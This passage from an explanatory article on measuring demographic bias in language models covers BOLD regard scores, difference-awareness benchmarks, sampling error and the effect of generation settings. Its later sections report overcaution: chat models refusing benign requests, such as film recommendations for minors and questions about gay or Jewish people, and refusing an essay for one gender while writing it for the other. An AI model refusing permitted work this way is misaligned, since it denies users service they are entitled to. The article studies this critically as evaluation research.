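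The regard results for race go against the paper's main claim. Negative regard appeared in 13.8% of Wikipedia's sentences about African Americans and 12.5% of those about European Americans, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. None of the models had a gap above 0.9 points. Four of them produced negative regard far more often than Wikipedia, in roughly 25% to 34% of texts, but at almost the same rate for both groups. Judged only by the gap between groups, these four were slightly better than Wikipedia, even though they portrayed both groups negatively more often.

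For religion, negative sentiment was most common in texts about atheism (13.2%) and Islam (10.4%), and least common in those about Buddhism (3.9%) and Hinduism (1.4%). The figure for Hinduism means very little because it represents only one text out of 72. BOLD has just 12 prompts about Hinduism, and the 72 texts include those from Wikipedia as well as the five models.

The emotion scores are better evidence that the models introduced differences that weren't in the original Wikipedia sentences. For all five models, fear was more common in texts about Islam than in texts about Christianity, by 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points. In the Wikipedia sentences, it was 0.4 points more common for Christianity. The smaller differences could be due to chance, but the subject alone doesn't explain the larger ones, because the models' texts and the Wikipedia sentences began with the same words.

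Dhamala and colleagues compare the models' text with Wikipedia, but they warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline. Its contributors are not representative of the population, and its sentences had many of the same biases as the models' text.

### Fascism, persecution and illness

Every model wrote a higher share of negative texts about fascism than about any other ideology. Dhamala and colleagues state that they included fascism to see how models write about extreme ideologies, and that negative text about it shouldn't count as bias. They were concerned instead that some models wrote positive text about fascism more often than about some other ideologies.

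The exemption is sensible, but the standard of equality gives no way to decide which other groups should get one. One possible answer is that we owe equal treatment to people but not to ideas. BOLD's race prompts name individuals, while many of its religion and politics prompts describe beliefs. A harsh sentence about a religion's rules could be fair criticism, but readers may take it as a judgment on believers. The high figure for atheism could come from hostility to atheists or from accounts of arguments about God.

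Accurate text about persecution creates the same problem as reports of a civil war. A model could narrow the sentiment gap between Jews and Lutherans in 1930s Europe by leaving out the persecution, which would make the text worse. Measuring regard would help, since being a victim doesn't lower it. Comparing the text with a good history book would also help.

The same problem arises with some professions. BOLD's instructions for crowdworkers give a sentence about someone who "died of lung cancer" as an example of negative sentiment. Text about a cancer nurse or a homicide detective will contain more sentences like this than text about a florist. BOLD largely avoids the problem by scoring professions for gender polarity, but Huang and colleagues compared sentiment across 29 occupations. On their measure, a model would score better if it wrote as positively about murder investigations as about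 baking.

### The identity-blind model

Suppose a model produces the same distribution of completions whatever group the prompt names. Any scorer that uses only the completion will then give every group the same distribution of scores. The model passes every test of whether its completions are equal across groups, but anything it writes that is true of one group and false of another will sometimes be wrong.

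For example, suppose a model ignores which religion a prompt names, and a researcher asks it to name the main scripture of six religions, each with a different scripture. The model's probabilities for the six correct answers stay the same from one prompt to the next and add up to at most 1, so on average it is right at most one time in six.

A model could get similar regard scores for all six religions without this kind of blindness, by writing accurately and respectfully about each. But an equality test can't distinguish this model from the blind one, and writing less about the group can be an easy way to reduce a gap, as happened with the training penalty Huang and colleagues used.

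In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model on 10,000 prompts and answers that never mentioned a person. The resulting model was nearly blind to identity, and they call it "invariant and unhelpful". When they trained it further to give answers that people prefer, its answers improved, but race and gender affected them more. The first version had also missed the stage of training that usually makes a model helpful, so this doesn't prove that ignoring identity had made it unhelpful.

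Ignoring race can leave a bias in place. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested how often models assigned "black" rather than "white" to negative things, where an unbiased model would choose each about half the time. A base model chose "black" 64.1% of the time. A version trained further to avoid harmful output gave fewer openly racist answers but chose "black" 91.4% of the time. When the prompts also contained names associated with race, the rate was 38.5%. The paper's explanation is that the trained model took "black" and "white" as colours, so it didn't apply what it had learned about race. If so, some of the 91.4% may reflect figures of speech such as "a black mood" rather than associations with Black people.

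### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on tests that reward identity-blindness. They classify 32 of the 37 bias benchmarks they reviewed as tests of this kind. They are inconsistent about BOLD, which they quote as an example of the problem but list in an appendix among the tests that require awareness of differences.

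One benchmark consists of eight multiple-choice tests with 2,000 questions each. The correct answer picks one of two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. Four of the tests cover facts about religion, occupations, US law and asylum. One question asks whether Catholics or Protestants could more reasonably have sought asylum in the United States in 2014 because of persecution in Mexico. The correct answer is Protestants, so a model that treated the two groups alike would be wrong.

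The other four tests depend on values that the researchers state openly. One is based on the view that a false assumption about someone does more harm when it fits a stereotype. Another is based on the view that employers should try to hire more people from minority groups that are underrepresented in well-paid jobs. Someone who rejects these values would mark the answers differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scores.

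Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions where the groups differ. Let W be the number of times the model picks one group when it should have treated them alike. The two scores are:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always treats the groups alike gets half the questions right but scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that picks a group every time, and picks the right one whenever the groups differ, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about 1/3 on both.

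Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten chat models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older bias benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case, and some models got factual questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences mostly led models to treat groups differently even when they shouldn't have.

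The scores are sensitive to the prompt's wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the hiring test ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 versions of the prompt.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that models can recognize relevant differences but tend to fall back on equal treatment. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment and then answer it. This gave the highest difference awareness of the five prompting methods compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

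It is less clear that the models' judgment improved. Only half the questions called for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B chose it for at least 98.9% of the questions on every test. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 10.6% to 96.7% of them, depending on the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from pushing models towards different treatment whether or not the question calls for it. On two of the four tests, the final answers hardly changed even when the researchers replaced the first decision with a wrong one.

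All this is only indirect evidence about open-ended completions, which Wang, Phan and colleagues deliberately left out. A prompt such as "The woman worked as" doesn't indicate whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be.

### Distance from real-world frequencies

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) applied two standards to the same texts. Four chat models wrote 200-word descriptions of people and then listed each person's religion, politics, sexual orientation and social class. The prompts gave either a label, such as "a Hispanic man", or a name, such as "Juan".

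Their stereotype score measures how much these attributes differ between groups. It takes the largest difference between any two groups within gender, ethnicity and age, and averages the three. Their deviation score compares the descriptions with US survey data and gives the share of comparisons that show a statistically significant difference. These are GPT-4o mini's scores when the prompts used names:

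| Attribute | Stereotype score | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.373 | 0.972 |
| Religion | 9.157 | 0.347 |

GPT-4o mini described nearly everyone as liberal, whatever their ethnicity. This is close to equal treatment but a poor description of the United States. Its descriptions of religion differed much more between groups, yet fewer comparisons with survey data showed a significant difference.

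A deviation score can be low even when an error is large, because it counts significant differences without measuring their size. When the prompts used labels, GPT-4o mini described 98% of Asian people as Buddhist, far above the real share among Asian Americans, but its deviation score for religion was only 0.292.

The score can also miss small minorities. Most groups had just 50 descriptions. If 5% of a group belonged to a particular religion, a fair sample of 50 would contain no members of that religion about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If the model never mentioned that religion, the difference would not be significant, so the model's score would not rise.

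### When matching the world is the harm

With labels in the prompt, GPT-4o mini described 38% of Hispanic people and none of the White people as lower-class. Only the figure for White people differed significantly from survey data. If the goal is to match real-world frequency, the model should therefore describe more White people as lower-class, rather than fewer Hispanic people. If the goal is the same rate for both groups, it could change either figure.

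Whether the 38% is harmful depends on the use. Someone who asks about incomes in the United States needs an accurate rate. A lender who used that rate in place of an applicant's own income would be discriminating, even if the rate was accurate. Fiction falls in between, because each poor Hispanic character may be believable, but thousands of stories with the same pattern could reinforce a stereotype.

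A model can also exaggerate a real majority. If 60% of the people in an occupation are men and the model always picks the most likely word, as it does at temperature zero, every worker it describes could be a man.

The real-world figures may be biased too. If police search one group more often than another, they will catch more of its offenders, and conviction records will exaggerate its share of crime. A model that matched those records would repeat the error.

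Demir and colleagues try to choose a standard separately for each prompt. They sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts, which differed only in race or gender, into three kinds: those where the difference should not affect the answer, those where a correct answer depends on it, and those where treating the groups alike or differently is acceptable. They found they could train a model to treat groups alike on the first kind without making its answers worse where the group matters. They acknowledge that these labels are contestable value judgments.

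Many sentence-completion prompts would be hard to label this way because they set no clear task. "The Muslim man worked as" could be the start of a news report, a novel or a summary of employment statistics, and each would need a different comparison.

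## Sampling error, generation settings and summary statistics

Completions vary from run to run, so two groups would rarely get the same score even if the model treated them identically. A claim of bias therefore requires a third premise, that the gap is larger than chance would produce. The size of the gap that chance can produce depends on the number of completions and prompts and on how researchers summarize the scores.

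### The gap between two groups

The standard error of a gap is roughly how far the measured gap would move if someone repeated the test with new completions. For rates p_A and p_B, based on n_A and n_B completions, it is:

SE = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

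Abid and colleagues reported violent completion rates of 66% for Muslims and about 15% for Christians. With 100 completions per group, the 51-point gap has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 39 to 63 points, so chance variation among completions can't explain it.

The invented example of hostile completions is less clear-cut. With 12 of 200 completions flagged for one group and 30 of 200 for the other, the gap is 9 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 15. After the further training, the counts were 1 and 3, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 2.9, which is compatible with no gap or with one of nearly 3 points.

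The formula is unreliable for counts this low. If the scorer flagged nothing for either group, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends alternatives.

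### Summaries of many groups

Tests with more than two groups often summarize the disparity between them in a single number. Suppose a model produces hostile text 5% of the time for each of six groups. Every summary of disparity based on these true rates is zero. The table shows what a researcher would measure on average, in percentage points.

| Summary | How to calculate it | 100 completions per group | 1,000 completions per group |
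|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest rate minus lowest rate | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean, with extra weight on large distances | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the mean | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Worst group | Highest rate minus the mean | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Sampling error raises some groups' measured rates and lowers others'. Over many tests, these errors average out to zero in the difference between two named groups. The four summaries in the table can't be negative, so errors in either direction can only push them above zero.

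The range also grows with the number of groups. If every group has 100 completions and a true rate of 5%, the average range is about 2.5 percentage points for two groups and 8 points for 20 groups. A model could seem more biased by nationality than by gender only because the test covered more nationalities than genders. These summaries are still common. For example, *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the range and standard deviation to compare the mental-health support that models give to different groups.

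In simulations, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. Every summary statistic they tested overstated the true disparity between groups, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. They studied the accuracy and error rates of predictive models, but the same arithmetic applies to rates of hostile text.

They recommend using the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, because its upward bias has a simple formula. On average, the variance of the measured rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error. The correction is therefore:

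corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error

Suppose the measured rates for six groups are 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 7% and 8%, with 100 completions each. Their variance is 5.2 and the average squared standard error is 4.7, so subtracting gives a corrected variance of 0.5. This lowers the estimated standard deviation from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. With the same rates but 1,000 completions per group, the average squared standard error would be 0.47 and the corrected standard deviation would be 2.2. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias.

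A common way to calculate a confidence interval for the variance is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data, recalculates the variance each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. Resampling adds a second round of chance variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result as from the original estimate. In a simulation of 100 groups with no disparity, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance and for the variance with a single correction never included the true value of zero. With the double correction, the intervals included it 99.7% of the time.

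The Wasserstein-1 distance is also biased upward. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples of 50 from the same distribution are about 0.06 apart on average, and two samples of 1,000 are about 0.014 apart. Huang and colleagues' distance of 0.13 between bakers and accountants came from 1,000 completions each, so it is much larger than chance would produce. After the extra training, the human-labelled distance between designers and accountants was 0.056, which is about what chance alone would give with 50 sentences each, so that test was too small to show whether any gap remained.

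A randomization test works for any of these summaries. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the completions of each template, recalculates the summary and repeats this about 1,000 times. If few of the shuffled results are as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation for the disparity. Marcuzzi and colleagues used this type of test to compare separate questions with forced choices.

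The deviation score that Wang and colleagues used counts significant results. With larger samples, smaller differences become significant, so the score tends to rise with the number of descriptions even if the model stays the same.

### Variation between prompts

The interval of 39 to 63 points applies only to the prompt "Two ___ walked into a". The gap might be 20 points with another prompt, and sampling more completions of this one wouldn't show that. To generalize to other prompts, researchers also have to account for the variation between prompts.

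Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap from prompt to prompt, P the number of prompts and n the number of completions per group for each prompt. The standard error of the average gap is then:

SE = √(τ²/P + (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))/(P × n))

The table assumes that both rates are about 10% and that τ is 5 percentage points.

| Prompts | Completions per group for each prompt | SE ignoring variation between prompts | SE including it |
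|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The first three designs use the same number of completions, but the one with 100 prompts is far more precise. In the last row, generating ten times as many completions from the same ten prompts reduces the full standard error only from 2.1 to 1.6.

Completions of the same prompt tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that standard errors that account for clustering can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

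A simple way to account for variation both between prompts and between completions of the same prompt is to calculate the gap for each prompt and treat those gaps as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √P, where P is the number of prompts, gives a standard error that includes both kinds of variation. Ten prompts then count as ten data points, however many completions there are, and a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

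Researchers can also bootstrap the prompts. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), a study of bias in image-recognition models, did this for its main results. It reports that the intervals widened and that the interval for the weakest result came to include zero.

Ignoring the variation between prompts is reasonable if the question is only about the prompts in the test. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its "generalized" accuracy, and shows that the two require different estimates of uncertainty. The underlying report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends a statistical model that can also show where the variation comes from.

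### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers often call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no true difference. If every country had the same true score, testing all 45 of Huang and colleagues' pairs of countries this way would produce about two significant gaps by chance. Testing each pair separately on each of the ten templates would produce about 22.

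The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0011. This keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%, but it can miss many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among those called significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position i a limit of 0.05 × i divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its limit is significant, and so are all the smaller ones.

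Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.024, 0.035 and 0.20. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01, so only the smallest passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass.

Neither method helps if researchers try several scorers, temperatures and prompt sets but count only the tests they publish.

### How test settings change the result

Akyürek and colleagues varied the settings of these tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3 to see how much the results changed. They compared groups by dividing one group's average score by another's, so a women-to-men toxicity ratio above 1 means the text about women was more toxic on average.

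The clearest disagreement was between two toxicity scorers applied to the same GPT-3 output. The ranges cover two temperatures and two completion lengths.

| Prompts | Women-to-men ratio, Detoxify | Women-to-men ratio, Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD (Wikipedia openings) | 1.60 to 1.83 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| HONEST (templates) | 1.22 to 1.88 | 1.29 to 1.41 |

On BOLD, one scorer rated the text about women as much more toxic than the text about men, and the other rated it as less toxic. The prompts may have contributed to this disagreement, because Akyürek and colleagues scored each prompt together with its completion. All four settings also used the same Wikipedia openings, which makes each scorer's agreement across settings weaker evidence.

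Completion length also mattered, but its effect depended on the prompts. With GPT-2 and BOLD, the toxicity ratio for women and men rose from 1.07 for completions of 10 word-pieces to 1.43 for 50. With the HONEST templates, it changed little over the same lengths, from 1.27 to 1.23. A researcher who used only BOLD might therefore conclude that longer text is more biased.

The effect was larger for religion. With 10 word-pieces, text about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text about Hinduism, but with 40 it was only 3.8 times as toxic. BOLD has so few prompts about Hinduism that the ratio would be unstable if that group's average toxicity were very low.

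Changing the temperature could reverse a gap. With completions of 10 word-pieces, GPT-2's text was more toxic for men at a temperature of 0.6 and for women at 1.0. The number of completions kept also affected the size of a gap. When Akyürek and colleagues kept only the most toxic of 20 completions per prompt, the ratio for Hispanic and European Americans was 1.32, and when they kept the ten most toxic, it was 1.05.

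The published tables have no confidence intervals, so chance could account for some of these changes, especially reversals between ratios close to 1. One of the sentiment scorers is also questionable, because the paper describes it as trained for sentiment on SQuAD, which is a question-answering dataset. The disagreement over toxicity doesn't depend on that scorer.

Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could choose settings that hide a bias. They recommend publishing a table with a row for each combination of prompt set and settings, a column for each scorer, and another column for human ratings of a sample. They left the human ratings column blank in their own example.

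Newer kinds of model have more settings to check. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and can fill in several at once, instead of writing one word at a time. Filling in more at once is faster but can reduce quality. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models with 24 combinations of settings, using questions about two people in which the context often doesn't reveal the answer. Each model's bias score varied by more than 40%, and the ranking of the models changed.

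Training on examples of unbiased answers generally lowered the bias scores of two of the three models, but one of those two still ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the settings. Saito and colleagues also found that some fast settings often made a model fail to answer in the required format. These failures don't count towards the bias score, so the results for those settings are less reliable.

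### Comparing models in ROBBIE

ROBBIE compares base models on six prompt sets, five of which allow comparisons between groups. The group that fared worst depended on the prompt set. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, where "negative" means toxic for the first three sets and negative regard for the other two.

| Prompt set | Group with the highest negative rate | 95% interval for that rate |
|---|---|---|
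| BOLD | Islam | 0.9% to 11.1% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written prompts) | Latino | 16.8% to 24.2% |
| AdvPromptSet (online text chosen to provoke toxicity) | Jewish | 23.4% to 25.7% |
| Regard (original templates) | The gay person | 31.4% to 38.1% |
| HolisticBiasR (expanded templates) | An addict | 50% to 100% |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the prompt sets cover different groups. For example, only the expanded templates include addicts.

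The wide intervals are a bigger concern, because rates for small groups vary more, so these groups are more likely to rank worst by chance. For a smaller version of GPT-2, the worst group in AdvPromptSet was "other sexual orientation", with an interval from 0% to 46.7%. The released version of AdvPromptSet has 15 prompts with that label, compared with more than 50,000 labelled "female".

Esiobu and colleagues compare models using a BiasScore, which is meant to be lower for less biased models. For each prompt set, they find the overall rate of negative completions and a 95% bootstrap interval for each group's rate. The BiasScore is the percentage of groups for which the top of the interval is above the overall rate.

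Under this rule, a group is more likely to count towards the BiasScore if its sample is small. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and one group's rate is 8%. With 100 completions about that group, the upper end of its interval is about 13%, so the group counts. With 1,000 completions, the upper end is only 9.7%, which is below the overall rate, so the group doesn't count.

The BiasScore can also rank models in the wrong order. A model with the same true rate for every group would score about 97%, because the top of the interval would be above the overall rate for about that share of groups. If another model had a 2% negative rate for nine groups and 50% for a tenth, with 1,000 completions each, it would score only 10%, because the overall rate would be 6.8% and only the tenth group's interval would extend above it. Esiobu and colleagues recommend also tracking the rate for the worst group, which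 would reveal the difference.

The prompt sets disagree about which model is more biased, as a comparison of GPT-2 XL with OPT-175B shows.

| Prompt set | GPT-2 XL BiasScore | OPT-175B BiasScore |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| ToxiGen | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| AdvPromptSet | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Regard | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| HolisticBiasR | 66.8% | 84.5% |
| Weighted average | 67.3% | 83.3% |

OPT-175B has the lower BiasScore on three of the five sets but a much higher average. HolisticBiasR has far more groups than the other sets, so it largely determines the average. The original regard templates have six groups, so a single group accounts for the 16.7-point gap on that set.

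The two models also used different generation settings. GPT-2 used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled from the 40 most likely words at each step. OPT used a temperature of 1.0 and sampled from the smallest set of words whose probabilities added up to at least 90%. Esiobu and colleagues ran another model, LLaMa 7B, with both sets of settings. Its average BiasScore was 66.7% with GPT-2's settings and 75.6% with OPT's. This 8.9-point difference is more than half of the 16-point gap between GPT-2 XL and OPT-175B, so the settings could explain much of that gap.

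Running LLaMa with OPT's generation settings also raised the rate of negative regard on the original templates from 18.3% to 24.9%, but lowered the BiasScore on that set from 66.7% to 50%. A change in settings can therefore make a model's text more negative overall while its measured bias falls.

### What to report with a gap

Readers need several details to interpret a gap:

- each group's rate or average score, and the number of completions behind it
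- the full list of prompts, with the gap for each one
- a confidence interval, and whether it includes variation between prompts
- for a summary of several groups, the value that chance alone would produce
- the number of groups, scorers and settings tested, including those that showed no gap
- the model version, any system prompt, the temperature, any limits on word choice and the maximum length
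- the scorer's version, the date of scoring, any threshold, and whether the scorer saw the prompt
- the rules for selecting or discarding completions, and how many were discarded for each group

For example, a report might give hostile rates of 6% for group A and 9% for group B, based on 100 prompts with 10 completions per group for each prompt. If the true gap varied between prompts by 5 points, as in the earlier example, the interval for the 3-point gap would be about 0.5 to 5.5 points, which excludes zero, and the p-value would be about 0.02. If this were the largest gap among 15 pairs of groups, it would fail the Bonferroni correction, and it would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg method only if several other pairs also had low p-values.

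## Refusals and near-zero scores in chat models

Researchers designed most of these tests for base models. Given "Why are Muslims", a base model usually writes the rest of the question. A chat model treats the prompt as a message from a user. It may complete the question, answer a likely version of it, warn against stereotypes or refuse to reply. The mix of responses can differ between groups, so researchers have to decide how to score the ones that aren't completions. Chat models also write openly hostile text so rarely that many scores are close to zero for every group.

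### How refusals change a gap

Suppose a researcher sends a chat model 1,000 prompts about each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Answers | 900 | 400 |
| Hostile answers | 36 | 24 |
| Hostile share of answers | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Hostile share of all prompts | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Group B fares worse if the researcher excludes refusals, and group A fares worse if the researcher counts them as harmless. Both calculations are correct. The first gives the rate of hostile text among answered prompts, and the second gives the rate among all prompts.

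Neither rate shows what the model would have written if it had answered every prompt. If every refused prompt would have led to hostile text, the rates would be 13.6% for group A and 62.4% for group B. If none would have, they would be 3.6% for group A and 2.4% for group B. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from this test which group the model would have treated worse. Excluding refusals means assuming that the refused prompts were no riskier than the others, which is unlikely because developers train models to refuse risky prompts.

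Refusals can distort sentiment even more. If a model refuses 10% of prompts about group A and 60% about group B, and its answers about both groups average 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, counting each refusal as a neutral 0 lowers the averages to 0.45 and 0.20. The 0.25 gap comes entirely from refusals. Scoring the refusal text doesn't solve the problem, because refusals often contain words like "sorry" and "harmful" that can lower a sentiment score.

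A refusal can also be a harm. In one *HALF* test, models recommended films to users described by age, gender and ethnicity. A small Llama model refused more than 2,200 requests, and 99.4% of the refusals involved minors. *HALF* attributes the low scores on this task to safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but elsewhere it describes similar refusals as implicit discrimination. The second description seems better. A teenager who gets no recommendations receives worse service than an adult who gets ten, whatever the reason for the filter, and excluding refusals would hide that difference.

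### Refusals and toxic answers in seven chat models

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, measured refusals alongside toxicity, sentiment and regard. They adapted a method for studying search engine autocomplete suggestions. They gave seven open chat models 12 unfinished questions, such as "Why do" and "What should", about each of more than 170 groups. They ran every prompt with and without a general safety instruction, which gave 4,176 short answers per model.

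Answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as refusals and were left out of the other scores.

| Model | Refused, no safety instruction | Toxic answers | Refused, with safety instruction | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 71.6% | 1 | 98.7% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 6 | 45.2% | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 40.4% | 1 | 26.6% | 8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 18.3% | 6 | 15.6% | 7 |
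| Sailor 7B | 8.4% | 12 | 9.5% | 60 |
| Starling 7B | 7.0% | 0 | 24.3% | 1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 162 | 0% | 222 |

Starling refused few prompts and wrote almost nothing toxic, so a model can avoid toxic answers without refusing often. The safety instruction didn't reliably help. It made Mistral and Qwen refuse less often, and Sailor wrote five times as many toxic answers with it as without it.

Llama 2's results show how misleading a score can be when it leaves out refusals. With the safety instruction, the model's score for positive regard rose from 29 to 81 out of 100, by far the highest of any model. But it refused so often that the 81 is based on only about 27 answers. Two of those answers, or about 7%, were toxic, compared with 0.2% without the instruction.

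Even the refusal rate depends on how refusals are detected. With the safety instruction, a list of phrases put Llama 2's refusal rate at 99%, while a classifier put it at 51%. The two methods agreed on 77% of answers overall. Some of the disagreement may come from answers that mix refusal and compliance. Falcon often completed a prompt with a stereotype and then apologized for it, and a rule that checks only the opening words misses the apology.

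Refusals also varied between closely related groups. Several models refused prompts containing the word "gay", while prompts about bisexual, asexual and pansexual people led to few refusals. Answers about asexual people had particularly low sentiment, but comparing them with answers about gay people would be unfair because the models had refused many prompts about gay people. Similarly, Leidinger and Rogers found no toxic answers about Jews, but three of the models often refused prompts about Jews.

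Prompts about ethnic groups produced 75 toxic answers and those about sexual orientation produced 14, but the test covered 49 ethnic groups and only 10 groups defined by sexual orientation. The average was about the same, at 1.5 and 1.4 toxic answers per group, so the difference in totals doesn't show that the models treated ethnic groups worse. Falcon produced most of the toxic answers, so the counts are weak evidence about the other six models.

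### Essays that a model will write for only one gender

Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, tested whether models refuse evenly across groups. They asked for essays on why one group is better than another, then swapped the groups. GPT-4 refused to explain why men are better than women at solving problems through innovation, on the grounds that this would involve harmful gender stereotypes, but it wrote the essay on why women are better than men.

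The full test has 11,948 prompts covering ten characteristics. A language model judge, which agreed with human labels 90.6% of the time, scored each essay from 2 (strongly favours the group that the prompt favours) through 0 (balanced) to −1 (favours the other group). Refusals scored 0. All five models scored higher on prompts that favoured women:

| Model | Prompt favours women | Prompt favours men | Gap |
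|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.64 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |

Refusals alone could produce these gaps. If every essay GPT-4o wrote scored 2, refusing 13.5% of the prompts that favoured women and 32.5% of those that favoured men would give averages of 1.73 and 1.35. GPT-4o could also get the same averages without refusing any prompts, by writing more balanced essays when the prompt favoured men. Both are unequal treatment, but a user would notice refusals much more easily. The judge recorded refusals separately, so reporting them by gender would show which explanation is right.

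Scoring refusals as 0 can also make a model look fair. Llama 3 refused most of the prompts about sexual orientation, so most of its scores were 0 whichever group the prompt favoured. It had the lowest measured bias of the five models on sexual orientation, although its average bias across all ten characteristics was the highest.

Adding "please do not rely on stereotypes" to the prompts lowered most of the gender scores, but it widened the gap between the scores for men and women in four of the five models. For GPT-4o, the scores fell to 1.41 and 0.82, and the gap grew from 0.38 to 0.59. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's tendency to argue that either gender is better, but it had a larger effect when the prompt favoured men.

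The scores measure whether a model applies the same rule to both genders, which tests of toxicity and sentiment can easily miss. They don't measure how often a model would favour women without being asked, because the prompts ask for a biased essay.

### Toxicity scores of about 0.001

*HALF* ran eight models on BOLD, the Wikipedia prompts that Dhamala and colleagues compiled. The newest models are from the first half of 2025.

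| Model | Average sentiment | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.196 | 0.00101 |
| Llama 8B | 0.124 | 0.00120 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.249 | 0.00121 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.295 | 0.00147 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.232 | 0.00186 |
| o4-mini | 0.200 | 0.00193 |
| Llama 1B | 0.179 | 0.00218 |
| Llama 3B | 0.155 | 0.00230 |

Classifiers give even harmless sentences a small score, so an average of 0.001 could come entirely from harmless text and doesn't mean that one text in 1,000 is toxic. Because scores can't be negative, at most 0.2% of Claude's texts could have scored above 0.5.

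Llama 3B's average toxicity score is 2.3 times Claude's, but the difference is only 0.0013. It could come from a few toxic texts or from slightly higher scores on thousands of harmless ones. Gaps between groups are ambiguous in the same way. *HALF* reports unusually high toxicity for Llama 1B and 3B on prompts about Islam and about sewing occupations. In a group of 100 texts, a single text that scored 0.9 would add 0.009 to the average, nine times Claude's overall score. Reading the highest-scoring texts would show whether the model wrote abuse or the classifier made a mistake.

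This is a floor effect, like the one Hemmatian and Varshney described when InstructGPT produced few violent completions. A much larger sample helps. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two rates, the number of completions needed per group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

When one group's true rate is double the other's, detecting the difference takes about 200 completions per group if the rates are 10% and 20%, but about 23,500 per group if they are 0.1% and 0.2%.

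Even if none of n completions is toxic, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 completions, that limit is 0.3%. For 12 completions, one for each of BOLD's prompts about Hinduism, the exact limit is 22%.

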